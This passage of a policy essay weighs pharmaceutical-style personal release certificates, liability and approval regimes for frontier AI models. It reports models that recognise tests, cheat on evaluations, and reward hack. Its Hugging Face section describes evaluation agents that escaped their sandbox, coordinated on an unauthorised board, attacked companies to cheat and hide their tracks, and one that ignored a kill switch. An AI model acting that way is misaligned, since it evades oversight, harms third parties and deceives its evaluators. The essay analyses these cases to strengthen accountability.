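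In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that executives should face consequences if they knowingly release a system that poses serious risks, under-resource or ignore their safety teams, or hide problems. Tsetis, who co-founded a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, does not want to punish every failure, and he leaves open whether liability should be civil or criminal. His main argument is that a checklist specifies what to test, while personal liability makes a company's leaders worry about what the list omits. That may be true of a chief executive who can order new tests, but QPs signed for valsartan at their own risk for years and the list still omitted NDMA.

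Other proposals call for a responsible person but don't require a signature for each model. Anthropic has proposed a law requiring each developer to identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for its safety framework. This officer would resemble the French responsible pharmacist more than a QP. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by the physician Schons, suggests "AI Officers" as a possible counterpart to the doctor responsible for a clinical trial at one site.

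Stassen (2025) connects QPs with AI in *The European Qualified Person*, but his subject is the use of AI in making medicines. The certificate below is an invented example that no legislature or company has proposed.

### A certificate for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table adapts the QP's batch certificate to this model and adds two fields. One is for evidence, which the QP's form lacks because the evidence stays in the batch record. The other is for known faults, because developers release models they know make mistakes, whereas a batch of tablets that fails a test does not go on sale.

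| Field | Entry for GPT-6 Astra | Can the signer complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| Identity of the weights | A code computed from the file of weights, with the version numbers of the filters and instructions that run with it | Yes, but outsiders cannot check the code without access to the file |
| Permitted uses | General use; the most advanced cybersecurity abilities only for selected testers | Partly: the signer can list who gets access, but not everything they may do with it |
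| Standard certified against | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version in force on the day | Partly: the document exists, but OpenAI wrote it and was already rewriting it |
| Evidence | Capability and alignment tests, assessment of the safeguards, recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group | Partly: OpenAI can list the reports, but it produced most of them |
| Known faults | Tests that the model failed, and what OpenAI did about them | Yes, as far as OpenAI looked |
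| Certification statement | The model met every release criterion that OpenAI had set in writing before the tests | Only where such criteria exist |
| Signer | Sam Altman or the person he designated | A name, yes; a licence, no |
| Date | The day of signature, before release | Yes |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The code in the second row, called a hash, changes if anyone alters even one weight, so it identifies a version more exactly than a batch number identifies a tablet.

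The signer can complete the fields that identify the model, but the fields that give the signature its value (the standard, the evidence and the licence) are incomplete or empty. A QP who certifies cetirizine can write that the batch complies with the Irish marketing authorisation, and anyone with access to that document can check the claim. If Altman signed for GPT-6 Astra, he would be certifying that OpenAI was satisfied with its own tests.

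### No agreed specification

Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong with a medicine. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the example of liver damage, which researchers have studied for so long that regulators have standard measurements and statistics for it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that nobody can yet list the possible harms of frontier AI or assign probabilities to them.

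The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the same gap in OpenAI's proposal for federal law, which specified the legal structure in far more detail than the measurement methods and thresholds that structure depends on. State law does not supply them either. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what developers must disclose.

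Defenders of a certificate can answer that a specification need not be complete. The valsartan specification was incomplete, and nobody concluded that QPs should stop certifying blood-pressure tablets. A developer could set limits before testing, for example that the model must correctly report whether it has finished a task in at least 99.5% of trials. The signer would then certify the result. Draft EU rules on AI in medicine factories similarly require manufacturers to approve acceptance criteria before testing begins (PharmTech, 2026).

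Limits on rare and dangerous behaviour would be expensive to test. Schons uses the statistical rule of thumb that if 3,000 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would succeed. If one in 1,000 could succeed, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Schons applies the rule to teams that each spend $1 million trying to misuse a model, so the test would cost $3 billion. Even then, the attempts might not be independent, because teams that learned from the same manuals would tend to miss the same methods.

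For ordinary faults, such as a model's false reports about its own work, OpenAI could have set and published a numerical limit. For catastrophic misuse, the signer could certify only that testers had tried and failed a stated number of times. As long as each developer writes its own specification, a company with lax limits will get a certificate more easily than a careful company will.

### Evidence from the developer and its model

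Unlike a tablet, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also look for a way to pass without doing the task. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found frontier models routinely trying to cheat, often flagrantly. Testers can catch flagrant cheating, so a signer should worry more about a model that passes cleanly because it has recognised the test.

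Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of being sued can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on them to find these risks. Personal liability could make this worse, because a signer could avoid blame for ignoring a test result by never asking for the test.

QPs face a milder version of both problems. Factory staff in India may choose the tablets that a laboratory in Portugal tests, and EU rules respond with audits and random tests after import. An AI signer could similarly insist that:

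- outside assessors run some tests that the developer's training staff have never seen
- staff compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, and explain any difference
- the certificate lists the tests that the signer asked for and did not get.

The last point answers part of Ramakrishnan's worry, because a signer could no longer benefit from not knowing. A developer could also certify in two stages, as factories do with cell therapies. The signer would first allow access for a small, closely monitored group, then certify general release after reading the results. This would not catch a model that behaved well until it had millions of users, and no test now available can rule out that possibility.

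### When an update makes a new batch

QPs can certify a batch because it does not change afterwards. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, sometimes without announcing it. Researchers are also working on models whose weights would change constantly as they learn during use. Ball therefore wants the law to regulate the company instead of the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related case for regulating a developer's activities as a whole, including work not tied to a particular model, such as guarding against sabotage by insiders.

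The hash removes any doubt about which version the signer certified, but testing is harder to solve. If a full set of tests takes four weeks and the developer changes the weights every week, three further versions will appear before the first result is ready. Medicines law deals with a similar problem by classifying changes, so that a company needs a variation for some of them and only an internal assessment for others. A developer could do the same:

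1. For a small correction, staff repeat a short set of tests, and the signer certifies the new hash.
2. For new training that could add abilities, staff repeat all the tests.
3. For a change to the filters or to the tools that the model can use, staff repeat the tests that the change affects, even if the weights are identical.

Perhaps the signer should decide which changes are small and record the decision, since the developer would be tempted to put most changes in the first group. A model that learned continuously would not fit any of the three groups. The draft EU rules exclude such models from critical work in medicine factories, and a signer could refuse them for the same reason.

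The certificate is still needed even if the company is regulated. Under European medicines law, inspectors license the factory and a QP also certifies each batch.

### No profession to discipline the signer

A QP who signs dishonestly can lose a career that took years of study to enter, but AI has no comparable career. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes creating one by requiring engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *Licensing AI Engineers*, the engineers would also work together on technical standards for each field and police themselves. Schneier notes that the debate over licensing software engineers is decades old, which suggests that a licence for AI engineers will not come quickly.

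In *AI Malpractice*, Choi thinks strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, suits AI best for now. He expects the courts to change their approach over time, and they could later judge AI work by a professional standard in areas where experts disagree and have to use their judgement. Sharma criticises him for stopping short of licences.

A register run by a regulator would be quicker to set up than a profession. Britain's financial regulators already have such a system for senior managers. They can act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. When they consulted on a separate responsibility for AI, most of the feedback opposed it. Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability* describes their alternative, in which the manager in charge of retail lending, for example, also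 answers for any AI the lending department uses.

The QP role also began without a complete profession behind it. In 1975 the Council let people who were already doing the work carry on, and a chemist who works as a QP in Germany still has no professional code. A regulator could begin by registering the staff who now run safety evaluations, and could strike off those who sign falsely. The main weakness would be that there are only a few frontier developers, so a signer who fell out with one would have few other employers to turn to and might hesitate to refuse to sign.

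### A signer who could never pay

SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage. A signer with $2 million in savings and property could pay for 0.2% of that damage. Making the signer liable for the rest would add nothing to deterrence, because a $1 billion judgment would leave the signer no worse off than a $2 million one.

The company therefore has to provide the compensation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the grounds that no single victim or business customer could absorb or insure such losses. The damage might exceed everything the developer owned, so a legislature would also have to require insurance or a fund, as the German Medicines Act does on a much smaller scale.

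Penalties for the signer would mark conduct as wrong, whereas damages, as Slabe observes, only move money between two parties. A signer who certified honestly and carefully should owe nothing. A careless one could lose the licence, and one who lied could go to prison. These penalties would matter as much to a signer at OpenAI as to a QP in Hesse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A release certificate cannot prevent harm that a model does before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating agents, models that plan and act for themselves, with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company. According to Slabe, they did this to cheat on the evaluation and cover their tracks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and others that OpenAI had not released, according to Tom's Hardware's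 *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.

METR and the research group Redwood investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". In its own analysis, it described agents that kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, adopted one another's goals and pursued a good score instead of the intended result.

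Anthropic then checked its past evaluations and found three intrusions it had missed. Its test environments had been open to the internet because of a misunderstanding. Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, a choice Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. He also cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not even require OpenAI to report the attack.

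The certificate would have to come earlier, before staff start a risky evaluation. EU law already works this way for experimental medicines, which a QP must certify before patients in a clinical trial receive them. For an evaluation, the signer would certify the environment rather than the model:

- the agents cannot reach the internet, and specialists have tried to get out and failed
- someone watches what the agents do and can stop them all at once
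- the evaluation uses no more dangerous abilities than it needs.

This might well have prevented Anthropic's intrusions, because a person who had to prove that the environment was closed would probably have found that it was not. The OpenAI case is more doubtful, because its environment was supposed to be isolated and a careful signer could still have missed the way out that hundreds of agents later found. Monitoring would then have mattered more than isolation. Tom's Hardware reports that in one case an OpenAI agent did not respond to a "kill switch" and staff had to stop it manually, so the second item on the list needs a real test too.

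Signing for each run would be impractical for a company that does thousands. The signer could instead certify an environment for a given period and type of evaluation, much as the QP at a central site vouches for a hospital based on audits.

Slabe proposes a criminal offence that would fit this kind of harm, modelled on a British law about failure to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold and that the company had developed it and put it to use, including internally. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. He bases the proposal partly on Dotterweich and Park but would convict the company rather than its officers, although as a policy adviser in Australia he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which officers can receive up to 25 years in prison.

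A personal certificate would complement this offence, since it would record which precautions the company had taken and who had checked them. The company might also use the certificate in its defence, arguing that a licensed person had approved everything. A court should then ask whether the signer had enough time, staff and authority to find a fault.

### What the signer would gain and lose

The following figures are invented, and only the relations between them matter. Suppose that:

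- a month's delay costs the developer $100 million, and nobody else loses by it
- a serious failure of the model would cause $10 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $1 billion
- a month's further work would halve the chance of such a failure
- after a failure, the signer has a 50% chance of losing the licence, which would cost $3 million in earnings, and a 5% chance of going to prison, which the signer would give $10 million to avoid.

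The signer's expected loss after a failure is $1.5 million plus $0.5 million, or $2 million. If the chance of failure is *p* without a delay, a month's delay cuts it by half. The public gains from waiting if *p*/2 × $10 billion is more than $100 million, which requires *p* to be above 2%. The developer gains only if *p*/2 × $1 billion is more than $100 million, which requires *p* to be above 20%. The certificate is meant for the range between 2% and 20%, where the developer wants to release a model that the public would want it to hold back.

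The signer's choice depends on the personal cost of refusing. Suppose a well-protected signer who refuses loses only $10,000, through a smaller bonus and some unpleasant meetings. An exposed signer who refuses has a 10% chance of being dismissed and losing shares worth $1 million, an expected cost of $100,000. By the same method, the protected signer refuses when *p* is above 1%, and the exposed one when *p* is above 10%.

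| Chance of failure | Best for the public | Best for the developer | Protected signer | Exposed signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Release | Release | Refuses: too cautious | Signs |
| 5% | Wait | Release | Refuses | Signs: too compliant |
| 15% | Wait | Release | Refuses | Refuses |
| 30% | Wait | Wait | Refuses | Refuses |

On these figures, the signer's interests match the public's if refusing costs the signer $20,000. That is 1% of the signer's expected loss, just as the cost of the delay is 1% of the damage.

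Legislators might try to make the exposed signer more cautious with harsher penalties. If the signer lost the licence after any failure, regardless of fault, and had a 50% chance of prison, the expected loss from a failure would rise to $8 million. The exposed signer would then refuse any model with a failure risk above 2.5%, which is close to the right level. The protected signer would refuse above 0.25% and block many models that the public would want. Legislators therefore have to set penalties and protection against dismissal together. A law that copied Germany's penalties and France's company office without adjusting either could easily make signers too lenient or too strict.

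Money from the employer can outweigh all of this. If the developer promised a $1 million bonus for a launch this month, a signer with an expected loss of $2 million would gain by signing however high the risk was. The bonus would cost the developer 1% as much as the delay. A law on signers would have to forbid pay that depends on release dates, including shares the signer can sell soon after a launch. A developer with several signers could also ask the most compliant one to sign.

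Real signers would not know *p*. A signer who cannot tell whether the risk is 1% or 10% will probably seek whatever would protect them in an investigation, which usually means more documents. This may improve the tests or only add paperwork.

### Three other versions of the certificate

A legislature could choose a narrower statement, a wider scope or a signer from outside the company.

| Version | What the signer states | GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld | Hugging Face attack | Main weakness |
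|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework only | The company completed every step in its published framework | The signer might have been able to sign | Not covered, unless the framework has rules for evaluations | The company writes the framework |
| Internal use as well | The company met its criteria before staff or agents used the model, and again before release | The signer would have had to record the faults before internal use | Covered | Many more signatures, and slower research |
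| Outside signer | An independent person has examined the evidence and found that it meets the criteria | Depends on access to internal tests | Covered only if the contract includes evaluations | The signer depends on the developer for information and perhaps for fees |

The framework-only version would be the easiest to introduce, because a signer can check whether staff completed a step, and a false statement would be a clear lie. It would also have been the least useful for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's framework covers that model's faults only indirectly.

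Ball has developed the idea of outside certification furthest, though his certifiers would be organisations rather than individuals. Developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies. A developer certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, and the government could withdraw their authorisation, according to the excerpts in *Liability for misuse of models*. Competition could improve the methods, but it could also lead developers to choose the most lenient body. Ball acknowledges this danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

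Payment raises the same difficulty. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has presented to members of Congress, outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would assess developers and their models. Developers could pay these evaluators, provided that payment did not affect the evaluators' independence. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes this as a conflict of interest. The EMA has the same concern about auditors who receive a bonus for a favourable report. A regulator could collect the fees and assign the signers, so that developers could not choose their own.

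An outside signer would still know less than a good inside one, because a safety researcher who works with the model every day hears that something is odd long before it appears in a report. The version that covers internal use, with an inside signer whom the employer cannot easily dismiss, would probably have caught the most problems in 2026. It would also be the most burdensome, because researchers would have to wait for a signature before using their own models.

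### Drug-style approval for AI

Some lawmakers want the government to approve models instead. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as releasing it. They distinguish this from rules that require only tests, audits or disclosure, because it lets the regulator refuse permission.

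The case for approval rests partly on incentives. A regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would, so companies test more. Companies also need approval for future products, which gives them a reason to behave well with the present one. Schons estimates that safety testing and quality work take up 50% to 90% of the cost of developing a drug, compared with a low single-digit percentage at AI developers. His AI estimates come from unnamed insiders and rough figures, but a large gap would remain even if they were considerably wrong. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion from the law of damages. He wants the government or neutral experts to make sure in advance that developers investigate risks properly.

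Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for medicines, and frontier AI meets only some of them:

- The regulator can identify the companies. There are few frontier developers, so this holds.
- The regulator can identify the product. A molecule stays the same, while a model changes and its customers adapt it.
- Tests can measure the risks. For many of the worst harms from AI, they cannot yet.
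- The regulator can see that companies are developing and testing a product. Trial registers and insurers make this hard to hide for medicines, but a developer can use a model internally for months without telling anyone.

They also note that risks from AI may spread beyond its users and that many actors handle a model before it does harm. They do not reject approval, but they want governments to experiment and learn from other kinds of AI regulation first. Ball is more sceptical and thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. Schons adds that drug trials test whether a medicine harms the patient, not whether someone could use it as a weapon.

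US proposals include both strong and weak forms of approval. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the most advanced models would need government approval before deployment. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. A federal judge would decide. Senators have also discussed a duty of care, government auditors and a role for the courts, but Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described any such bill as unlikely to pass because of President Trump's opposition.

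The US government may already be approving some releases informally. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an American advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers face a veto without the published standards that make a drug regulator's refusals predictable and open to challenge.

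Medicines law requires both regulatory approval and a personal signature. Without an approved standard, a person certifying an AI model has to rely on rules that their employer wrote. A regulator with no signer to rely on would have to examine every weekly update itself. It might work for the regulator to approve the tests and limits for a family of models, and for the signer to certify each version. The developer would then need a new approval only to change the limits or add a dangerous ability. The regulator would need staff who could judge the quality of the tests, and most people who can do that now work for the developers.
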